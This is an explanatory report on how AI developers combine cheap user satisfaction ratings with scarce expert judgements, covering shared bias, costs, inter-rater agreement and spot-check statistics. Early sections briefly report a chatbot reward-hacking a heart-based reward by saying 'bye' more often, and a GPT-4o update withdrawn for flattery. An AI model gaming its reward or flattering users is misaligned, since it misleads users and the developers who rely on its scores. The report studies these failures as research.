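# Combining user satisfaction ratings with scarce expert review in AI training: designs, costs and failures

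## Why do satisfaction ratings need an expert check?

Satisfaction-based feedback is any signal of how much users liked an AI system's answer, such as a thumbs up, a heart or a star rating. Companies that run chatbots can collect it in bulk at little cost, because users supply it as they go. They use it to train the large language models (programs that generate text) that power the chatbots. But people often ask a chatbot something because they do not know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can tell whether the reply was clear and polite, but usually not whether it was right.

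Expert anchoring is one response to this. A developer uses a small number of judgements by qualified practitioners, such as physicians or lawyers, to check, correct or limit a signal built from lay ratings, which come from people without professional training in the subject. The number has to be small because experts are expensive. For illustration, if a lay rating costs $0.50 and an expert judgement costs $25, one expert judgement costs as much as fifty lay ratings.

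### From a rating to a trained model

Ratings change a chatbot in three steps. First, users rate some of its answers. The developer then trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict what rating any new answer would get. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot, called the policy in this role, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is needed because training takes far more scores than users will supply.

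*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop on the Meta AI chatbot. Users could press on a message to leave a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a message would get a heart. The model ranked a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. During policy training, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the best-scoring one guided the update. Two further reward models, for helpfulness and safety, balanced the one trained on hearts.

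With the heaviest weight on hearts, live users left 28% more of them, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of messages containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This happened because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and past messages with "bye" had earned hearts twice as often as average. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure.

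For medical or legal answers, the more important finding is in the paper's appendix, where the team reports that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and was probably useful only for tone and style. The model predicted hearts very well, with scores that correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users across ten versions of the chatbot, but hearts carried little information about truth.

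### Scattered error and shared bias

Ratings go wrong in two ways, and only one of them gets better with more ratings. Suppose that rater *i* gives an answer the score

*r*ᵢ = *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *q* is the score the answer deserves, *b* is an error that raters have in common, and *e*ᵢ is that rater's own error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The average over *n* raters is *q* + *b* plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If personal errors have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the remainder is typically about 0.2 points with 25 raters and 0.03 points with 1,000. The term *b* stays exactly where it was.

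Many independent ratings can together produce a reliable label even when each rater is often wrong. For example, a patient might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. One answer correctly says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, so the patient should avoid it unless the prescriber agrees. The other is a brisk, confident yes. If 1,000 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of preferring the correct answer, about 600 will prefer it, with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so a majority for the wrong answer is almost impossible.

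Now suppose that all 1,000 prefer the confident yes, because it is shorter and settles the matter. The developer has spent $500 on ratings that unanimously favor the dangerous answer, and nothing in the data reveals the problem. Another 10,000 ratings from the same kind of people would not help. A much weaker bias can also mislead the developer. If each rater has a 55% chance of preferring the wrong answer, the majority of 1,000 will prefer it more than 99.9% of the time. The reward model will then favor confident answers even on questions that nobody rated.

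Both kinds of error turn up in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a technical report on social chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers had three annotators judge each pair of answers, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. The models scored 70.9% and 71.0% respectively on test pairs with unanimous judgements, so the noise in single ratings did no measurable harm, though the developers warn that tasks needing factual precision may require stricter agreement. Stricter agreement would not remove a shared bias, however, because a filter for unanimous judgements would keep the 1,000-to-0 vote.

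The same developers found several biases that users shared in their thumbs-up data. Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. This is a problem for a medical chatbot, which may need to ask about other medicines or the patient's age before answering.

### Do lay people notice a poor medical answer?

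Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with about 300 people in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* summarizes the same study under its later title.

The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, a telemedicine site, kept the doctors' replies, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early large language model. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. By these marks, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy. An answer had low accuracy if most of its marks were maybe or no, so this group included doubtful answers as well as clearly wrong ones. The researchers then selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and showed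 each participant ten at random.

In the first of three experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than a coin toss. In the second, 96 participants rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Measure | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
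| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and satisfaction, while low-accuracy AI answers scored about the same as the doctors'. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in the last two rows, so MIT Media Lab's statement that participants would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention" is stronger than the data support.

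Lay ratings carried some information about accuracy, since satisfaction was 0.26 points higher for accurate AI answers than for doubtful ones. But satisfaction was also 0.22 points higher for doubtful AI answers than for the doctors' replies. If those averages held in a larger sample, a reward model would learn both preferences almost equally strongly. Participants found the doctors' replies, which came from HealthTap, harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. The replies were terse and some had typing errors, which may explain part of the second gap. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, so their own health was not at stake.

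In the third experiment, labeling the answers as written by a doctor raised participants' trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

The physicians were biased too. Shekar and colleagues asked three of the original four to rate the doctors' replies as well. Knowing which answers came from the AI, the three physicians scored it significantly lower than the doctors on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of these measures. Different people did the two sets of ratings, so the contrast may be partly due to the raters rather than the blinding. Still, the physicians who assigned the "high" and "low" labels knew they were reading AI output, so the 44% may be too harsh.

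### What newer studies add

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the errors a rater would have to catch have become rarer. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports occasional inaccuracies in AI answers but generally no major harmful errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians flagged almost no invented facts. They rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay raters liked all three models about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians thought more accurate and complete were the ones lay people found harder to understand. With ten lay raters, this evidence is suggestive at most, and Afolabi and colleagues describe the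 two groups as generally aligned. The comparison is also limited because the lay raters scored ease, trust and usability rather than accuracy.

A preregistered experiment with 1,502 American adults gives better evidence of a shared bias. For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) wrote advice that either matched common expectations or contradicted them, with every version meant to be accurate. Participants rated the counterintuitive advice less credible, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 3.46 for the expected advice. The gap was 0.20 points for a question about diet and 0.48 for one about chest pain, so in these two scenarios the bias was larger where a mistake would do more harm.

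The same experiment qualifies the idea that people overtrust advice simply because it comes from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human nurse scored 3.53, against 3.13 for an "AI nurse" and 3.21 for ChatGPT. This difference matters less for training than it seems, because chatbot users know that every answer comes from an AI. The AI label therefore lowers the ratings of all candidate answers alike, while the penalty for counterintuitive advice affects only some.

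Omissions are even harder for users to notice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that if a reply describes a drug's benefits correctly but leaves out a dangerous interaction, the patient has no sign that anything is missing.

### Legal advice

People showed a similar preference for a chatbot's legal advice, though less is known about whether the chatbot or the lawyers were right. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the United Kingdom. Specialist lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, and participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. When the source was hidden, the chatbot's advice scored 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. When participants knew the source, the difference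 disappeared. Another 110 people tried to tell the two apart and did only a little better than chance. They would rank a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than the chatbot's 59% of the time.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so their result shows that participants preferred the chatbot's advice but not that they preferred incorrect advice. In one of their examples, a son asks about his father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot accepted the name and described an offence of causing unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 concerns breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. Both replies read well, and a lay rater would need to know the statute to choose between them. The chatbot's texts were shorter on average but harder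 to read according to a standard readability formula, and the researchers suggest that participants may have taken complexity as a sign of quality.

### What users are in a position to judge

Lay ratings are still useful because users know what they wanted to find out, whether the reply addressed it, and whether they could use it. An expert reading the exchange afterwards has to guess at all three. Han and colleagues criticize conventional training for serving the preferences of annotators who follow a company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. They also found that hearts were associated with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages that earned a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

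Patients can also give experts feedback on the experts' own writing. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated AI answers to questions about weight-loss surgery above physicians' answers for completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2), and slightly above them for clarity (4.8 against 4.6). Patients can judge clarity and empathy, but they can only partly judge completeness because they cannot see what an answer leaves out. A correct answer can also do harm if the patient misreads it, and experts are badly placed to notice when this happens.

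### Four designs and five failures

Developers can combine the two kinds of judgement in four main ways:

- In a spot-check audit, experts review a sample of answers that users have already rated.
- In a corrected reward model, a few expert labels adjust a model that has learned mostly from lay ratings.
- With expert rubrics, practitioners write weighted criteria that a good answer should meet, and an AI grader (a language model that scores answers) applies them at scale.
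- With a safety veto, a check can block an answer, a training example or a whole model release however high its satisfaction score.

Five failures test each of these designs.

*Scattered error* is the easiest to fix, because collecting more lay ratings reduces it cheaply. Correcting *shared bias* requires information from outside the group that has the bias, which is the main reason to pay experts.

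Satisfaction ratings can miss rare harms because users rate only a small share of messages. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 messages, and users rate one message in 1,000 regardless of content, they will rate a dangerous answer about once in ten million messages. A small expert sample can miss such answers just as easily.

Training changes the policy's behaviour, which undermines checks that were sound when the developer made them. The policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that no rater has seen. For version 12 of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel*, the reward model built on user traffic gave the higher score to the new version's answers 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The best-known public case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the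 company withdrew because the model had become too flattering.

*Errors by the experts themselves* limit how well all four designs can work. The physicians who marked AI answers down when they knew the source are one example. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines, evaluators at three levels of experience nearly always agreed that physicians' answers were better than a chatbot's, but agreed poorly on which answers contained factual errors. A developer who treats such judgements as correct will train the model on the experts' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

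## What does a lay, expert or AI judgement cost, and how reliable is it?

The illustrative prices of $0.50 for a lay rating and $25 for an expert judgement both fall within the range that researchers and AI companies pay, but that range is wide. Ten minutes of an expert's time can cost from just over $1 to more than $80. A developer also has to consider how reliable each judgement is, because two doctors judging the same AI answer disagree about a quarter of the time.

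### Lay ratings

Text ratings from paid crowd workers cost more than users' hearts and thumbs but are still cheap. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people on Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies, $416 to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, or about $0.08 per comment. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), workers marked the opinions expressed in short texts. Each example cost £0.41, including platform fees, and was labelled by three workers, so one label cost about £0.14.

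The Prolific workers earned £9 an hour, or roughly $12. At that rate, $0.50 pays for two and a half minutes, which is about enough to read and score a 400-word answer. So $0.50 is reasonable for rating a full medical or legal answer but expensive for rating a short comment.

### Expert time

US lawyers earned a mean wage of $89.35 an hour and a median of $76.76 in May 2025 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), which gives a baseline for the cost of their judgement. These figures leave out benefits, the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, so they understate what a company would have to pay for many experienced lawyers.

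AI companies often recruit experts through agencies such as Mercor. The Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, reports that Mercor offers physicians $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* also gives a maximum of $250 for a dermatologist. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor's AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and that a psychiatry expert can earn up to $350. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering $400 to civil rights attorneys. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on checking AI graders, cites up to $500 for cancer specialists. Many of these figures are the top rates in job advertisements, and most workers probably earn less.

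At the other extreme, physicians with at least five years of clinical practice earned $4 for each pair of answers they compared for *ProMedical* (2026), a method for training medical models. Each comparison took about half an hour, so they earned about $8 an hour. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, two experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour.

| Expert | Hourly rate | Ten minutes |
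|---|---|---|
| Physicians, *ProMedical* | $8 | $1.33 |
| Legal experts in China, *LexPilot* | $15 | $2.50 |
| US lawyers, median wage, Bureau of Labor Statistics | $76.76 | $12.79 |
| US lawyers, mean wage, Bureau of Labor Statistics | $89.35 | $14.89 |
| Physicians, advertised, Dagens PS | $110–250 | $18–42 |
| Illustrative price | $150 | $25 |
| Psychiatry experts, advertised, CBS News | up to $350 | up to $58 |
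| Civil rights attorneys, advertised, PYMNTS | $400 | $67 |
| Cancer specialists, *Metric Match* | up to $500 | up to $83 |

A developer that hires through an agency also pays the agency's share. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and that its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If those figures describe roughly the same period, clients pay about $1.37 for every dollar an expert receives. An expert would then receive about $110 of a developer's $150, which is close to Mercor's average.

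The time a judgement takes matters as much as the hourly rate. The two legal experts for *LexPilot* each checked 800 consultations in 15 hours, at about $0.28 per check, less than the illustrative price of a lay rating. They could work this fast because they only had to decide whether a client's question contained enough information. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics. That comes to 17.7 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 at the paper's rate of $100 an hour and $44 at $150. Judging one answer should usually take less time than writing a rubric, and ten minutes is a plausible allowance.

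### AI graders

The price of an AI judgement depends on the model and on how much text it reads and writes. In the hate speech study, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each, while the human labels cost nearly eighty times as much. The sentiment study estimated a cost per example of at most $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own machines and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, then a premium model. Both estimates assume 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per example. An expensive model that reasons at length can cost almost as much as a crowd worker.

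In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical chatbots, commercial AI graders cost between $0.0008 and $0.006 to check one answer against one criterion. Each consultation had about 13 criteria, so a full check of one answer cost between one and eight cents.

### Costs paid once

Prices per item leave out the work done before the first judgement. A developer has to recruit and screen experts, write guidelines for them, and test the guidelines. For *LexPilot*, the two legal experts each spent seven hours writing example consultations for 36 kinds of case. This cost $210, before the examples were used to generate more. Hisada's team, which included physicians, tested its approach on a few sample cases and then wrote guidelines covering 14 kinds of revision.

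If these preparations cost *F* and each judgement costs *c*, then *n* judgements cost *F*/*n* + *c* apiece. For example, forty hours of expert preparation at $150 an hour costs $6,000. If each judgement costs $25, the preparation raises that to $26.20 when spread over 5,000 judgements and to $55 when spread over 200. Expert anchoring uses few expert judgements by design, so preparation adds more to the cost of each one. Some of the preparation also has to be repeated when medical guidelines or laws change.

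Almost all the expense of an AI grader is the one-off cost of the expert judgements a developer needs to check whether the grader can be trusted. Having two experts each judge 100 answers costs $5,000, which would pay for 100,000 AI gradings at five cents each. Hisada and colleagues paid their physicians about 860,000 yen (roughly $5,500 at 155 yen to the dollar) and estimated their bill for commercial AI services at $60, though they ran their main grader on their own hardware.

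### Three ways to measure agreement

Nobody can look up the correct verdict on most medical answers, so researchers usually measure reliability by how often experts agree. Suppose two doctors each judge whether 100 answers are acceptable:

| | Doctor B: acceptable | Doctor B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A: acceptable** | 70 | 10 |
| **Doctor A: unacceptable** | 10 | 10 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which the verdicts match, here 80%. It can make the doctors look more reliable than they are, because some matches happen by chance. Each doctor accepts 80 answers in 100, and two people who each accepted 80% of answers at random would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

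*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means that the doctors agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

*Balanced F1* gives both verdicts equal weight, however rare one of them is. The F1 score for each verdict is twice the number of answers on which both doctors gave it, divided by the number of times the first doctor gave it plus the number of times the second did. This is 140/160 = 0.875 for "acceptable" and 20/40 = 0.5 for "unacceptable". Balanced F1 is the average of the two, 0.69. The 0.5 is more relevant to a developer worried about harm, because it means that when one doctor calls an answer unacceptable, the other agrees only half the time.

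Raw agreement and kappa can give opposite impressions of the same reviews. When two physicians reviewed the criteria for *JHealthBench-L*, they agreed on 93.7% of them, yet kappa was close to zero. They had marked nearly every criterion "no issue", and random marking at the same rate would have produced about 93.6% agreement. At least one physician objected to 65 of the 1,020 criteria, but they almost never objected to the same one. Hisada and colleagues take the result as a sign that the criteria were good. The lack of overlap also suggests that each physician missed most of the problems the other noticed, and that a third might have found more.

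### How often do clinicians agree?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71% to 77% agreement among clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It calls this level of reliability "fair".

The post gives only percentages, and how far these exceed chance agreement depends on how many replies the clinicians called undesirable. If they called half undesirable, 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance alone would produce 68% agreement and kappa would be 0.19.

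Hisada and colleagues give enough detail to avoid this problem. They adapted 79 patient consultations to the Japanese health system from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Two doctors read one AI answer to each consultation and marked whether it met each criterion. A group centred on the team's own physicians settled the disagreements, producing a reference standard of 997 verdicts on 77 answers.

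Before adjudication, the two doctors agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that had the same wording for both, with a kappa of 0.51 and a balanced F1 of 0.756. The F1 matches the agreement rate because the doctors used "met" and "not met" about equally often.

### Do AI graders match a doctor?

The team then compared nine grader configurations with the adjudicated standard. Some configurations used the same model with different amounts of reasoning before the verdict. The score error in the table is the average gap between the grader's overall score for an answer and the score from the adjudicated verdicts, where full marks are 1.

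| Grader | Balanced F1 | Score error | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.851 | −0.046 | own hardware |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 | $0.00586 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | −0.130 | $0.00135 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −0.141 | $0.00084 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −0.080 | own hardware |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reasoning | 0.824 | −0.192 | $0.00226 |
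| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low reasoning | 0.820 | −0.192 | $0.00223 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low reasoning | 0.820 | −0.109 | own hardware |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 | $0.00111 |

More expensive models were not reliably better graders. Gemini with low reasoning cost a seventh as much as Claude Opus and did almost as well, and a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor scored highest.

All nine configurations scored above 0.756, the doctors' agreement with each other, but this does not mean that they judged better than a doctor. A mistake by either doctor can cause a mismatch between them, whereas a grader compared with a settled standard loses points mainly for its own mistakes. If each doctor is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 0.756 then gives a *p* of about 0.86, which puts a single doctor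 level with the best graders.

Measured against the adjudicated standard, the two doctors scored 0.858 and 0.898. Both scores were higher than any grader's, but the comparison favours the doctors because their own verdicts went into the standard. Two doctors who agree on 75.6% of verdicts and each have half of their disputes settled in their favour would match the standard 87.8% of the time, which is exactly the average of the two scores. The scores are therefore little evidence of who was right.

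A further check used English versions of 52 of the consultations and had no adjudicated standard. AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians who had originally judged HealthBench answers, while those physicians scored 0.728 against each other. Together, the comparisons suggest that a good AI grader applying doctor-approved criteria comes close to the reliability of one doctor, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

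The graders also shared a bias, as they all scored answers lower than the adjudicated standard. When the Qwen model graded the same answers three times, about 7% of its verdicts changed between any two runs. The test also covers only what the criteria mention, so an answer containing an invented fact that no criterion anticipates can still score highly.

The project also found errors in the original criteria, which experts had written. For a question about an antidepressant taken after childbirth, one HealthBench criterion awarded 7 points for suggesting a split or skipped dose, while another deducted 10 for advising such a change without first consulting the psychiatrist. In an emergency case, a criterion deducted 8 points for sound instructions on what to do while waiting for help. An AI grader that applied these criteria faithfully would have repeated the errors in every answer it scored.

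### Does disagreement come from the doctor or the case?

If a few harsh or lenient doctors caused most of the disagreement, a developer could replace them or adjust their scores. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tested whether they did, using 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion.

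The two researchers divided the variance in the doctors' verdicts ("met" or "not met") into three parts. Consistent differences in strictness between doctors accounted for 2.4%, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8%.

That last figure includes both real differences in quality between answers and doctors reading the same answer differently, so it is not the share of disagreement that cases cause. A rough calculation separates the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance among doctors on the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so about 60% of it is between doctors looking at the same case. Consistent strictness explains only about two of those 60 percentage points. The rest comes from doctors judging a particular case differently from a colleague, or from how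 they would judge it themselves on another day.

When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing individual doctors would do little to reduce disagreement. They also found no sign that doctors agreed more often within their own specialty, which matters to a developer deciding whether to pay specialist rates. But this test was weak because they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged.

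Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where the question was clear. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was about the same as for clear questions, at 13.4%. Adding the patient's age or list of medicines to a test question may therefore be a cheaper way to raise agreement than hiring another doctor. Most disagreement would remain, though, because ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed.

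No physician in the data judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. It could be a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormal cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What does a second or third expert add?

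A panel can correct some of these errors. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each expert is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, replacing one expert with a majority vote of three raises accuracy to 89.6% and the price from $25 to $75. Five experts reach 94.2% for $125. The 80% figure is slightly pessimistic, since under the same assumptions the 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians would mean that each was right 82% to 87% of the time.

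A developer can get the result of the three-person panel for less by calling the third expert only when the first two disagree. They disagree on 32% of answers, so the average price is about $58. It is harder to save money by predicting which answers will need a second opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this with features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion, and did only slightly better than chance.

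Assuming that experts err independently overstates a panel's reliability. Doctors learn from similar textbooks, follow the same guidelines and pass the same examinations, so when a guideline is out of date, many of them will make the same mistake. Suppose every expert is wrong on the same 10% of answers and errs independently on the rest, for a total error rate of 20% each. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time and a majority of five 89.0%, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

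Shared errors also make experts look more reliable. In this example, two experts agree on 82% of answers when they share errors and 68% when their errors are independent. A developer who chose the panel with higher agreement would therefore get the one whose majority is more often wrong.

A standard formula expresses the loss. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then *n* judges are worth about

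*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example with shared errors, ρ is about 0.44, so three experts are worth 1.6 independent opinions. The developer pays about $47 for each of these instead of $25.

This effect has been measured best in AI judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 language models three sets of questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another. By one measure, based on how often the models made the same mistakes, the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Doctors may share fewer errors than language models, but we can't assume that they share none.

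The same study suggests that the choice of panel members matters more than their number. Li and colleagues took panels of five or seven models and replaced at most two strong members, which duplicated the others, with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own. By their measure, this made the panels 25% to 56% more diverse, and accuracy also rose slightly.

Human experts trained in the same country probably share some assumptions. A HealthBench criterion about chest pain, written for Brazil, required answers to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues only translated the criterion into Japanese, none of 54 AI answers met it. 48 answers met it after they also changed the number to Japan's 119. Three Brazilian cardiologists would probably all have approved the original, but one Japanese doctor could have corrected it for use in Japan.

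## How many answers must experts spot-check?

A spot-check audit estimates what share of a chatbot's answers experts would approve if they read them all. At the illustrative prices, $10,000 buys 400 expert judgements, enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points. Lay ratings can make the estimate more precise for the same money, but only if lay people and experts seldom disagree. Ruling out rare dangerous answers takes far more expert time, because a sample of a few hundred answers will usually contain none.

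### Correcting a cheap average

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to combine a cheap rater with an expensive one. Their method belongs to a family that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Applied to lay raters and experts, it has three steps:

1. Lay raters judge every answer in a large sample.
2. Experts judge a random share *p* of the same answers.
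3. The developer takes the average lay rating and adds the average difference between the expert and lay verdicts on the answers that both groups judged.

For example, suppose lay raters approve 88% of 1,970 answers, and experts re-rate 360 of them. The experts reject 33 answers that lay raters approved and approve 3 that lay raters rejected. They approve 30 fewer than the lay raters did, which is 8.3% of 360, so the corrected estimate is 88% − 8.3% = 79.7%.

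In symbols, let *G*ᵢ be the lay verdict on answer *i* and *H*ᵢ the expert verdict, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". Let *ξ*ᵢ be 1 if an expert checks the answer and 0 otherwise. With *T* answers in total, the estimate is

(1/*T*) × the sum over all answers of [*G*ᵢ + (*ξ*ᵢ/*p*)(*H*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ)]

Dividing by *p*, the chance that an answer is checked, lets the checked answers represent the unchecked ones too. If experts check one answer in five, each difference they find counts five times.

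This removes the lay raters' shared bias from the estimate, whatever caused it, as long as the experts review a random sample of answers. If they reviewed only answers that had drawn complaints, the gap they found between lay ratings and their own would not apply to the other answers. Errors that the experts share remain, because the method estimates what experts would approve, which may differ from what is correct.

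Skipping the correction is risky even when lay raters agree with experts 90% of the time, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. At that level of agreement, the lay average can be up to ten points too high for one version of a chatbot and up to ten points too low for another. Lay ratings alone are then sure to rank the two versions correctly only if their true approval rates differ by more than 20 points.

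### What share should experts check?

Checking a larger share of the answers makes the correction more accurate but leaves money for fewer answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues express the trade-off with two formulas:

error = (1/*T*) × [Var(*H*) − MSE + MSE/*p*]

cost = *T* × (c_g + *p* × c_h)

Here the error is the expected squared difference between the estimate and the true approval rate. Var(*H*) is the variance of the expert verdicts, and MSE is the average squared difference between the expert and lay verdicts. For approve-or-reject verdicts, MSE is the share of answers on which the two disagree. A lay verdict costs c_g, and an expert verdict costs c_h.

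Their Proposition 1 gives the share that minimizes the error for a fixed budget:

*p* = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(*H*) − MSE)]

The formula holds if MSE is below Var(*H*) × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise the best share is 1, so experts should judge every answer and the lay ratings add nothing.

Suppose experts approve 80% of answers, so that Var(*H*) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and disagree with lay raters on 10%. At $0.50 and $25, the price ratio is 0.02, and

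*p* = √[0.02 × 0.10 / (0.16 − 0.10)] = 0.18

Each answer then costs $0.50 for the lay rating plus an average of $4.56 for expert checks, so $10,000 covers about 1,970 answers. The standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is about 1.75 points, compared with 2.0 for 400 expert judgements and no lay ratings. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of disagreement, and its last column gives the budget needed for a standard error of 2.0 points.

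| Lay–expert disagreement | Share experts check | Lay ratings | Expert judgements | Standard error for $10,000 | Cost of a 2.0-point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5,450 | 290 | 0.97 points | $2,400 |
| 5% | 10% | 3,470 | 330 | 1.35 points | $4,600 |
| 10% | 18% | 1,970 | 360 | 1.75 points | $7,700 |
| 20% | all | none | 400 | 2.00 points | $10,000 |

With 2% disagreement, the variance (the standard error squared) is about a quarter of what experts alone would give. With 10%, it is more than three quarters of the expert-only variance. With 20%, the lay ratings are useless to this estimator because MSE is larger than Var(*H*).

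The proposition gives a cut-off of 15.7% disagreement in this example. The real break-even point is lower, at about 14.8%, because a developer who relies on experts alone does not buy lay ratings.

Even a 10% disagreement rate may be optimistic for medical answers. The *JHealthBench-L* results suggested that a single doctor is wrong on about 14% of verdicts. If so, even a lay rater who was always right would disagree with that doctor about 14% of the time. A developer could lower the disagreement by comparing lay ratings with a panel's majority verdict, but each expert verdict would then cost more.

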